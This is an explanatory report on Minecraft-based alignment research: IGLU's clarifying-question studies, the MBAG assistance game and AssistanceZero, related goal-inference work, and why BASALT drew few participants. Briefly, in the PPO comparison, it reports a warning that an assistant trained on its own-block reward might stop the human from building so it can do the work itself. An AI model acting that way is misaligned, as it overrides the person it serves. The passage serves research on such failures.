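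Many of the ambiguous phrases were harmless. When an Architect wrote "that's perfect", nothing depended on what "that" referred to. In other cases, Builders guessed and later had to correct their work. When one Architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", the Builder started at once and later had to revise much of the result. Given the same conversation, a language model asked whether this meant mirroring the blocks across the middle of the zone. In another game, the Builder misjudged which block "the previous one" was and had to fix it, while a model asked which of two readings the Architect meant.

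People's questions were mostly about the task. Some Builders interrupted to ask whether a pattern was about to repeat, which could spare the Architect several instructions, and many built something first and then asked "like that?" The language models did neither. IGLU's 2022 data could not include building followed by a question, because a worker had to either build or ask.

Models that reason step by step before replying asked more questions, and more relevant ones, though only one person judged the relevance. Nobody answered the models' questions in this study either. The study shows that language models notice ambiguities that people pass over, but not how often a question would have saved work, which matters because an agent that asked about every ambiguity would be tiresome to build with.

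Studies of other kinds of task show what happens when agents do not ask. *VagueBench* (2026) tests agents on household jobs in a simulated home and finds that, given vague instructions, they keep the outline of the task but get important details wrong, such as where to do something. According to *CLARA* (2026), models that handle both images and text tend to overestimate how well they have understood a vague command. CLARA's system asks the user first, and in a user study its results came closer to what people had wanted. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) returns to IGLU's first subtask with more data, introducing a test of whether an instruction is ambiguous in a particular scene, with about 22,000 instructions in more than 700 scenes.

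*AmbiBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring how much asking questions helps. It gives agents that operate a phone the same kinds of task at four levels of clarity. AutoGLM, which cannot ask the user anything, completed 65 percent of the tasks with detailed instructions and none of those with ambiguous ones. MobileAgentV2, which cannot ask either, also fell to zero on the ambiguous tasks. Fairy is worse at carrying out clear instructions, but it overtook stronger agents on the ambiguous tasks because it could talk to the user. Fairy also differs from the others in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of asking.

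## A controlled experiment with an assistant that must guess the building goal

People reveal a lot about what they want as they build, without putting it into words. Neither competition used this information, because BASALT agents worked alone and IGLU's Architect gave instructions but placed no blocks. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues published an experiment with an assistant that builds beside a person and must infer the person's goal from their actions.

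### The game

The experiment uses an environment called the Minecraft Building Assistance Game (MBAG). A human and an assistant share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. At each step, each player can move one cell, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Only the human sees the target house, and the two cannot talk. The assistant sees the grid, including which player last changed each cell. Both players share a reward function, and the target house is the part of it hidden from the assistant.

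The reward is the fall in edit distance, which is the number of blocks that someone would still have to place or break to turn the grid into the target. If 150 changes remain and the human puts a plank where the target has one, 149 remain and both players receive +1. A plank in a cell that should stay empty costs them both 1. (The paper prints the formula with the sign reversed, but its text describes the rewards this way.)

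This reward does not include the human's effort. The assistant raises the total by doing part of the work early, because each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 5 percent. A correct block placed 20 steps from now is worth 36 percent as much as one placed now.

### Why the number of possible houses matters

The target houses come from CraftAssist, a collection that people built in Minecraft for an earlier study, with no instructions about what kind of house to build. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank the larger houses to fit and set some of the houses aside for testing. They estimate that there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20.

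With 20 goals, an assistant can store a probability for each one and update the probabilities with Bayes' rule after each human action. No computer can store probabilities for 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, and the assistant has never seen the test houses, so it has to learn what houses are generally like and predict the target piece by piece.

Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm for this, AssistanceZero, predicts each of the target's 1,100 cells separately, giving a probability to each of ten block types, including air. These probabilities don't capture how cells depend on each other, for example that a wall is either all stone or all wood. But the reward is a sum over cells, so the expected reward for placing a block depends only on the probabilities for that cell.

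### What a row of blocks tells the assistant

Suppose the human places four stone blocks in a row on the ground. An assistant trained on many houses can predict with fair confidence that this is the bottom of a stone wall, but not how long the wall will be. If lengths of four, six and eight blocks are equally likely, the fifth and sixth cells each belong to the wall in two cases out of three, so a stone block in either has an expected reward of 2/3 − 1/3 = +1/3. For the seventh and eighth cells, the expected reward is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the assistant should add two blocks and stop.

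Now suppose that, before the assistant acts, the human leaves the row and starts on something else. A person whose wall is four blocks long would always do this. If a person with a longer wall would do it 20 percent of the time, the probability that the wall is finished rises from 33 percent to

(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.2) = 71 percent

The expected reward for a fifth block is now −0.43, so the assistant should leave the wall alone. But if the assistant expects people building longer walls to wander off 60 percent of the time, the same behaviour implies only a 45 percent probability that the wall is finished, and a fifth block is still slightly worth placing.

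Waiting for more evidence also has a drawback. *MindZero* (2026) describes a similar task, in which a helper watches a person put together two blocks of particular colours. A helper that infers the goal late has little left to do, but one that commits early to the wrong goal can lose a lot of time.

Sometimes an assistant can't identify a person's goal, however long it watches, unless it also considers why the person chose one action over another. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with two stacked blocks and two possible goals. A low shape needs two more blocks at the side, and a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human places one block, then the robot places the last one.

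If the human first puts a block at the side, it could be a step toward either shape. Everyone who wants the low shape would start this way, as would half of those who want the tall one, since they can place their two blocks in either order. A robot that initially gives the low shape a 20 percent chance therefore raises it to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33 percent. The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top. If the human starts with a block on top instead, the robot's estimate for the tall shape rises to 100 percent. So a person who wants the low shape cannot get it with either first move.

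A robot that expects people to choose informative actions avoids this problem. It infers that a block at the side means the low shape, because someone who wanted the tall shape could have made that clear by putting a block on top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning is optimal in games where the human can send a clear signal without penalty. The proof assumes that the human reliably picks the best action, which few real builders do.

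MBAG's assistant had to learn from examples how to interpret people. In one case, it had built a house's stone walls one block too tall, and the human broke a single extra block. The assistant treated this as evidence about the height of the walls and broke the other extra blocks as well.

### A stand-in for the human

The assistant trained for about 8 million steps, far more than people could play with it, so Laidlaw and colleagues needed a program to stand in for the human. They recorded 18 building sessions with five people. In half of these, an experienced player helped without seeing the target. They then built eight models of human players and tested how well each one predicted people's actions and how its speed at building houses alone compared with that of real players.

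| Human model | Prediction error (cross-entropy) | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Behavioural cloning | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Cloning plus search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

An error of 1.89 means that the model typically gave a probability of about 15 percent to the action the person took, out of thousands of possible actions. The reinforcement learning model typically gave that action a probability of about one in 200,000. It builds houses efficiently, but not the way people do. The behavioural cloning model predicts people well but builds too slowly, because its small errors accumulate. The piKL method starts from the cloned model's probabilities and looks ahead for actions that earn more reward, which brings its speed close to a person's.

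Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight models of the human builder and tested it with all the others. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall. The models that maximised reward produced the worst, because an assistant that expects a perfect builder misinterprets an ordinary person's actions.

### Predicting the goal and planning ahead

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for games such as Go and chess, which chooses moves by simulating what might follow. Those simulations rely on the game's rules, which determine the result of each move and who has won. In MBAG, no rules specify what the human will do next or which blocks are right, so the assistant's neural network predicts both. The network also suggests promising actions for the assistant, estimates the total reward still to come, and has a memory of what has happened so far.

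At each step, the assistant runs a tree search:

1. It picks an action to try, favouring those the network suggests and those that have done well in the search so far.
2. It draws a likely human action from the network's prediction.
3. It works out what the grid would look like and calculates the expected reward from the goal probabilities.
4. It continues from there until it reaches a situation the search has not visited, and uses the network's estimate for everything after that.
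5. It passes the result back to the actions that led there and starts again.

After 100 rounds of this in training, or 20 in testing, the assistant usually takes the action that the search tried most often.

In step 3, only the human's actions carry information about the goal. The search therefore scores a simulated human block with the goal probabilities the network would give after observing that block, but scores the assistant's own block with the probabilities from before its placement.

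The recorded games then train the network to predict the target house and the human model's actions, and to suggest the actions the search chose. The goal predictions tended to fit the most recent houses too closely, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from earlier predictions. In a smaller test, the assistant built 25 percent of the house with the penalty and 18 percent without it. Without the memory, it built nothing useful.

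### The comparison with PPO

PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts an agent's policy directly from the rewards it receives, without planning ahead. Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant for 1,000 episodes on unseen houses, with the behavioural cloning model as the human:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human | Share of house built by the assistant |
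|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search in testing | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

With AssistanceZero, the human model finished more of the house with 42 fewer actions. The margins of error are about one percentage point for completion and three actions, so the lead over PPO is too large to be noise.

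PPO failed even though it could easily build a house when it knew the target. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant places is a guess, and most guesses are wrong, so the easiest thing to learn from the rewards is to place nothing. The reward also depends on what the human does, which the assistant can only influence indirectly, so it is hard to tell how much of the reward comes from the assistant's own actions.

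The best PPO version received extra training toward the correct block types, and its reward counted only its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that training on this reward no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it can do the work itself.

They also tried training PPO to predict the target house, as AssistanceZero does, but this cut the best version's share of the house from 7.2 to 2.8 percent. Access to the target in training therefore doesn't explain AssistanceZero's lead. The predictions seem to help when the assistant uses them to plan. The comparison wasn't perfectly even, though, because AssistanceZero had about 8.2 million training steps and PPO about 4.9 million, according to the paper's training settings. PPO might have improved somewhat with more.

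### Training the assistant like a language model

Laidlaw and colleagues also built two assistants with methods borrowed from language models. For the first, the pretrained assistant, they had the cloned human model build 10,000 houses, removed the targets from the recordings and trained a network to predict the builder's next action. Like a program that autocompletes code, this assistant acts when it is confident about what the person will do next and otherwise waits. For the second, they used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training a copy of the pretrained network further on recordings of the experienced player helping people, after trying 540 combinations of settings. This time the piKL model played the human.

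| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the human model about a quarter of its actions, and the other two assistants saved almost none. The difference in completion was within the margin of error because the piKL model nearly finished the house alone.

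The SFT assistant learned from only nine sessions with one expert, so its results are weak evidence about what imitation could do with more data. The comparison also leaves out the last stage of language model training, in which people compare the model's answers. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that more than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and nobody can say whether stepping left is more helpful than stepping up. But judges could compare longer clips, as BASALT's judges did, so whether AssistanceZero outperforms training on human preferences remains untested.

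### Sixteen people and four conditions

Sixteen human participants then tested the assistants. Each had a different house from the test set, which they saw as a translucent blueprint over the game. They built it once for practice and then four more times: alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player. The order varied because people get faster each time they build the same house. The expert had not seen the houses either, and the researchers didn't tell participants what kind of assistant they were playing with.

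Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the SFT assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided test, p < 0.05), and several were impressed that it learned from corrections. The paper calls AssistanceZero "nearly as helpful" as the expert but elsewhere describes a "sizeable gap". The second description fits the ratings better, because AssistanceZero trailed the expert by 0.9 points and led the SFT assistant by 1.4. With 16 participants, the ratings are uncertain by about 0.3 to 0.5 points.

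Laidlaw and colleagues have published videos of two participants in all four conditions. In other clips, the assistant watches a person mark the outline of a foundation and then helps dig it out, or continues a roof while the person works elsewhere. Digging inside an outline requires much less knowledge of the house than adding the final decorations. The share of the house an assistant builds therefore partly measures how much of the work is predictable.

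### Goals that a grid can hold

MBAG tests inference from behaviour more directly than either competition did. The human, the houses and the scoring stay the same while the training method changes, so differences in results come from the assistants. IGLU's winning Builder had instructions in English and still got most blocks wrong, but its score isn't comparable with those in MBAG, where an assistant can build only the parts of the house it predicts with high confidence and leave the rest to the human.

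As in IGLU, the target is hidden from the agent but used to compute the training reward. Here it is also used to train the assistant's goal predictions. This works because a target house is a list of blocks and a collection of such houses already existed. BASALT's house had to suit its village and not harm it, and no one has a collection of correct answers to learn from. A particular house that someone finds beautiful could be an MBAG target, but the assistant would only be copying their choice. The game also has no neighbours, so the assistant never has to consider them. Because the participants worked from a blueprint, they never had to decide what they wanted.

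Real users often change their minds. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) object in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* that existing assistance games assume one fixed goal from a set that the designer has listed in advance. In their example, someone starts with "buy cake ingredients", narrows this to a vanilla cake for 12, and adds "no dairy" after the assistant asks a question. Their method, GOOD, keeps several possible sets of goals in plain English. A language model proposes new sets as the conversation goes on and compares them in pairs to judge which is more likely. The assistant acts on sets that often win these comparisons and can ask about the others.

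Ma and colleagues report that GOOD matched users' wishes better than assistants that didn't track goals, in tests on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and coding. But language models played most of the users, and GOOD isn't guaranteed to find the right goals.

The assistant in MBAG also has only one person to help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) adds a bystander and shows that helping one person can reduce the other's influence over what happens. BASALT's instruction not to harm the village was about this kind of side effect, which a reward based on one person's goal doesn't measure.

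### Helping without guessing the goal

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) argues that inferring goals is difficult because people act imperfectly, may not know their goals and may change them. It instead proposes training assistants to increase a person's empowerment, roughly their ability to bring about different outcomes.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing code. The assistant learns to complete the longest stretch of text that a language model can easily predict and then stop, leaving the important decisions to the person. Digging out a foundation is similarly predictable work, but such an assistant would help little with the less predictable parts of a house, where MBAG's assistant can still learn from a correction.

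### Criticism of the framework and attempts to extend it

Some alignment researchers like assistance games as a framework but doubt that they fit deep learning. Training checks a network's behavior only in the situations it has met. Many networks could behave the same way in those situations, but only some would stay uncertain about what a person wants in new ones. AssistanceZero seems to address this doubt because it makes explicit goal predictions that a person could inspect, but those predictions may not explain what the assistant does. The policy doesn't have to consult them, and the assistant did just as well in testing when it chose actions directly from the policy, without search.

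Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using assistance games to train chatbots. The messages would be the actions, one language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the chatbot had completed it. They think this would give the chatbot an assistance game's incentives to ask questions and not to deceive. MBAG tests neither incentive, since its assistant cannot ask questions or deceive anyone. The judge would also be an ordinary reward function, so any mistakes in its judgements would become part of the goal.

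*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play the same game many times. Its algorithms bring the pair's average reward to at least 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of what the best joint plan would have earned, minus a shortfall that shrinks as they play more rounds. Ignoring slowly growing factors, the shortfall halves when the pair plays 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the two share a random string. The person also has to follow one of the algorithms, and the computing time grows with the number of possible hidden states, so the computation would be infeasible with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

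The most direct follow-up to MBAG came from Gensyn, a company that runs a shared computing network. Its *Introducing BlockAssist* presents a public demo built on the AssistanceZero set-up. The assistant starts with little more than the game's basic commands, and each session a player finishes becomes training data for the next version. Ordinary players could replace the 18 recorded sessions with a much larger dataset, but the announcement contains no controlled results, so it doesn't show whether the assistants improved. *Introducing CodeAssist* extended the idea to programming. Gensyn has since archived both products and no longer actively maintains them.

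## Why participation stayed modest

BASALT and IGLU depended on volunteers, and BASALT attracted fewer than its organisers had planned for. In 2021 they had room for 50 teams in the last round of judging, but only ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. Shah and colleagues report that only about five teams used a method of their own instead of adjusting the behavioural cloning baseline.

### The figures

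MineRL Diamond, the older contest that rewards each step toward a diamond, is the closest comparison because it shared BASALT's website and software. Its figures for three years come from Kanervisto and colleagues, the figures for both BASALT contests from Milani and colleagues, and the 2021 IGLU figures from Kiseleva and colleagues. The 2022 IGLU total combines 382 submissions to the Builder track and 696 to the track on clarifying questions. The last two columns show submissions per person and per team, which the organisers did not publish.

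| Contest | Scoring | Teams | People | Submissions | Per person | Per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond 2019 | Automatic | 47 | 1,115 | 662 | 0.6 | 14 |
| Diamond 2020 | Automatic | 95 | 707 | 490 | 0.7 | 5 |
| Diamond 2021 | Automatic | 59 | 468 | 1,190 | 2.5 | 20 |
| BASALT 2021 | Human judges | 37 | 358 | 271 | 0.8 | 7 |
| BASALT 2022 | Human judges, plus an introductory task with a reward | 63 | 446 | 504 | 1.1 | 8 |
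| IGLU 2021 | Automatic | – | 37 | 96 | 2.6 | – |
| IGLU 2022 | Automatic | 54 | 398 | 1,078 | 2.7 | 20 |

Shah and colleagues give rounder figures for 2021, about 300 people in BASALT and 450 in Diamond, which would make the ratios 0.9 and 2.6. On either count, people submitted about three times as often to Diamond and IGLU that year as to BASALT. Automatic scoring probably doesn't explain this difference by itself, because the first two Diamond contests also had it and people submitted to them even less often than to BASALT.

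### Who the figures count

The number of people who registered is a poor measure of how many took part. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports a limit of six people per team. The 47 teams of 2019 therefore had at most 282 members, although 1,115 people registered. BASALT had the same limit in 2021, so its 37 teams account for at most 222 of its 358 people. Some of the others were probably Minecraft players who had never programmed. Kanervisto and colleagues received messages from many such people and directed them to beginners' tutorials.

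IGLU's count of 37 participants in 2021 may leave out people who only tried the Architect track, because the organisers give it among the Builder track's results. The contest also ran on CodaLab that year, before moving to AIcrowd, where the Minecraft contests already had a following.

Submission counts are also hard to compare. Diamond limited each team to 25 submissions in the first round of 2019, whereas Happy Iglu, which won IGLU's Builder track in 2022, made 89. The three winning teams in that track made 138 of its 382 submissions, so a few persistent teams can raise the average a lot. In BASALT's 2021 contest, each submission covered one of the four tasks, according to AIcrowd, so its 271 submissions amount to at most 67 complete sets of agents, or fewer than two per team.

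The contests are closer in size if only the teams that made progress are counted. In Diamond's 2021 research track, 20 teams beat the behavioural cloning baseline in the first round and nine scored above zero in the second. IGLU had 15 active teams in its 2022 Builder track. BASALT had ten complete entries in 2021, and its 2022 leaderboard lists eleven teams. BASALT mainly lacked the many repeated attempts that the other contests received.

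### Working without a score

Shah and colleagues suspected four causes of the low turnout, including the lack of a reward function. Without one, a team could not easily tell whether a change had improved its agent. AIcrowd had warned at the start that this might mean "a slower and more complicated workflow".

The time limits of the four BASALT tasks add up to 25 minutes, so a team that wanted to see ten full-length attempts at each task after changing its training would have to watch more than four hours of video. A Diamond team could run 100 full episodes of 18,000 steps, as many as in the official evaluation, without anyone watching. At the maximum speed of 300 steps a second, this would take 100 minutes. IGLU's 2022 simulator could run the 192 episodes of its official test in about 20 seconds if each lasted as long as the winner's, not counting the time the agent needs to choose its actions.

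This probably discouraged BASALT teams from experimenting, but the early Diamond contests show that a score alone is not enough to attract submissions. In 2020 their organisers disguised the observations and actions so that teams could not write rules for particular items, and banned hand-written behaviour. Submissions fell from 662 to 490. In 2021 the organisers added an introductory track without these restrictions, and submissions rose to 1,190, although fewer people took part.

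Kanervisto and colleagues attribute the increase in activity to the new track. Its top three teams averaged 479 points, compared with 48.5 for the top three in the first round of the research track. Its agents were also the first in any MineRL contest to obtain a diamond. Several participants wrote to thank the organisers and said that getting started had been too difficult in earlier years. Scored competitions seem to attract more submissions when ordinary teams can improve their scores.

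BASALT's organisers copied the idea in 2022 by adding an introductory track, where the task was to make a diamond shovel and a reward function was provided. Submissions rose by 86 percent and the number of participants by 25 percent. Milani and colleagues credit the introductory track with part of the increase in submissions. Because about as many submissions as in 2021 scored above the lowest level, they concluded that the growth probably came from less experienced teams. They do not publish separate figures for the shovel task, but if it accounted for all 233 additional submissions, the four main tasks received no more than the year before.

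### A leaderboard with too few judgements

In 2021 BASALT teams could also follow their progress on a public leaderboard. Website visitors and other contestants supplied the comparisons, and each comparison earned an entry in a $500 lottery. Two of the five lottery winners were on teams that finished in the top three, which suggests that contestants did much of the judging.

Shah and colleagues write that the leaderboard had too few comparisons to be reliable and that the final ranking was completely different from it. A reliable leaderboard would have needed much more judging. Giving each of the 271 submissions 20 matches would take 2,710 comparisons, nearly as many as the organisers used for the whole 2022 final. If 80 percent were draws, as in 2021, each agent would still have only about four matches with a winner.

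The organisers replaced this system in 2022. According to the rules in AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022*, an organiser watched a single recording of each submission and graded it from 1 to 5, where 1 meant the level of a random agent, 2 the baseline and 5 a human. The grades ranked submissions only roughly and did not affect the final result.

This was quicker, but a small improvement is hard to detect from one recording. Suppose a team raises its agent's success rate on caves from 40 to 60 percent, and an organiser grades one recording from before the change and one from after, on success alone. The grade has a 36 percent chance of rising (0.6 × 0.6), a 48 percent chance of staying the same and a 16 percent chance of falling, so a team that trusted it would often abandon a good idea.

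The leaderboard is therefore a plausible reason why teams made so few attempts, but the participation figures are not enough to confirm it because the organisers introduced the new grades and the shovel task in the same year.

### The submission system and the "easy" task

Shah and colleagues also heard complaints that the web page was confusing and the submission system was hard to use, particularly with four tasks. Diamond ran on the same platform, AIcrowd, in the same year and received four times as many submissions, so the platform cannot be the whole problem. But Diamond had only one task, and its organisers provided browser-based notebooks, which let newcomers take part without installing anything, and a video guide to submitting an agent.

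Participants still had trouble submitting to BASALT in 2022. Forum topics in AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022* include an evaluation that timed out, a process that no longer existed and an error about missing files "for all environments".

The remaining possible cause was the difficulty of FindCave, which the organisers had meant to be easy. Even the best agents of 2021 found caves far less often than people did, which made it hard for teams to improve in quick steps. Difficulty alone did not keep people away from Diamond, where 25 teams far outperformed the baselines in the first round of 2019 although nobody obtained a diamond. A Diamond agent earns its first point for a single log and more for each tool it makes. But in BASALT, an agent that wandered near a cave and one that walked in circles could both fail, and a judge might well call the result a draw.

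### Publicity and rival contests

BASALT's organisers advertised it on Berkeley's AI research blog, Twitter and Hacker News. The news site VentureBeat and the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher also covered it, so lack of awareness is unlikely to have kept many people away.

However, BASALT was competing with Diamond and IGLU for people who could train agents in Minecraft, since NeurIPS hosted all three in the same year. Two team names, PA-P and Reforcos_de_Minecraft, appear on the 2021 leaderboards of both BASALT and Diamond. PA-P came second in the first round of Diamond's research track and last in BASALT. It may have put most of its effort into Diamond, or its methods may have needed a reward. Two teams are too few to show how much the contests drew people away from one another, and none of the organisers mentions this as a cause.

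### Prizes and sponsors

BASALT's prizes in 2021 came to $11,000. The top three teams received $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000, and two $500 awards went to the most human-like agent and to creative research. Another $1,000 went to people who helped other participants or won a lottery. KAIROS won the first prize and the award for human-like behaviour, so its four members earned $1,375 each if they shared the money equally. They had labelled more than 80,000 images, so the prize was probably not their main reason for entering.

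The cost of computing does not seem to have kept many people out either. The organisers offered $500 grants to participants who lacked the necessary resources. They approved 26 of 27 applications, and the grants cost more than all the prizes together.

In 2022 the prizes rose to $20,000, and AIcrowd announced a further "Blue Sky" award of $100,000 for an agent that the judges considered human-level on at least three of the four tasks. This award was more than 14 times the first prize of $7,000.

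No team won the award, because both human players finished above every agent on every task. The prizes that Milani and colleagues list as awarded total $20,000. KAIROS might have met the standard on one task in 2021, when judges in its own test preferred its waterfalls to those of human players, but it would have needed to meet it on two more tasks.

The larger prizes may have attracted some of the additional people in 2022, but their effect cannot be separated from that of the shovel task and the pre-trained models. The number of teams that beat the baseline rose only from seven to eight. IGLU's page on AIcrowd announced a smaller cash pool than BASALT's that year, $16,500 for both tracks and the research prizes, yet IGLU received more than twice as many submissions. Prize size therefore does not explain this difference.

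Several companies and foundations paid for the contests:

| Contest | Financial sponsors |
|---|---|
| BASALT 2021 | Open Philanthropy, Microsoft, AI Journal, OpenAI, Google |
| BASALT 2022 | FTX Future Fund, Microsoft, Encultured AI, AI Journal |
| IGLU 2021 | Microsoft, AIRI, Google |
| IGLU 2022 | Microsoft, Amazon, Google |

Open Philanthropy recommended a $70,000 grant to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative for BASALT. It hoped the contest would increase interest in learning from human feedback, including how to do so efficiently and in complex environments. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MineRL BASALT Competition* dates the award to July 2021, when the contest opened. The grant was more than six times the prize money, but it had little visible effect on the efficient use of feedback, since none of that year's top teams asked for any of the ten hours of live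 human feedback.

The FTX Future Fund was the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, shortly after BASALT's teams chose their final submissions. Milani and colleagues thank the fund for its support but do not link the bankruptcy to the contest or its future.

### What the 2022 changes achieved

IGLU grew far more than BASALT, from 37 people to 398. Kiseleva and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lower barrier to entry. The new simulator was fast enough for modern large-scale training, and the baseline had separate parts, so people with little experience of reinforcement learning could improve its language model without changing the rest. FelipeB and Chuang, which placed second and third in the Builder track, both took this approach.

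The organisers had also replaced the Architect track, in which no team had beaten the baseline, with the track on clarifying questions. In the new track, 19 teams beat the baseline at deciding when to ask a question, and ten beat it at choosing which question to ask. The track used written instructions and a record of the blocks in place, so teams did not have to train an agent to move. It received nearly two-thirds of IGLU's submissions.

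Submissions per person hardly changed, from 2.6 in 2021 to 2.7 in 2022. If both years counted people in the same way, the changes seem to have brought in more people without making each of them more active. Comparing only the Builder track is safer. Its submissions rose about fourfold, from 96 to 382, and the increase may have been larger because the earlier figure may include other tracks.

BASALT's main improvement was VPT, a pretrained model that could already move around Minecraft. But VPT also made the baseline harder to beat, and it did not make feedback easier to use, as KABasalt's software problems showed.

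A wider choice of baselines might have helped more. According to AIcrowd's page in 2021, the organisers might later release a baseline that learned from comparisons, and after the contest Shah and colleagues recommended adding more baselines. The 2022 teams still received only a behavioural cloning baseline for the main tasks. Diamond's organisers had offered three baselines for their introductory track alone, including one entirely hand-written. Most BASALT teams in 2021 built on the code they were given, so a working example of preference learning would probably have led more of them to try it.

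### Late results and the end of the contests

Human judging also delayed the results. BASALT's 2021 deadline was October 15, and the organisers announced the winners about a week before the December workshop. Shah and colleagues recommended leaving three months between the deadline and the workshop. The 2022 conference was also in December. Universität Bielefeld's *Bielefeld neuroinformatics researchers take second place in Minecraft-based AI agent competition* (2023) reports that the teams chose their final submissions in early November and that the organisers announced the winners the following March.

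Such a delay comes after the deadline, so it cannot have reduced submissions that year. It could have discouraged teams from returning, but BASALT grew after its late results in 2021. Judging cost the organisers more than it cost the teams. In 2022 the organisers spent almost $15,000 on it, about three-quarters as much as on prizes.

Neither BASALT nor IGLU appears to have run again after 2022. The organisers' reports on that year's contests, both published in 2023, give advice for future competitions but don't announce one or give a reason for stopping. Both groups published their data, BASALT's in 2023 and IGLU's in 2024. Researchers who later worked on the tasks still compared their agents with the 2022 entries, as the developers of Mirror did in 2026.

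Some alignment researchers have suggested that few people were still interested in learning values from demonstrations in video games, and that many who had worked on it switched to language models as these became more capable. This could help explain why nobody organised a third contest. But it is a poor explanation for the low turnout in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and both contests attracted more people in 2022 than in 2021.
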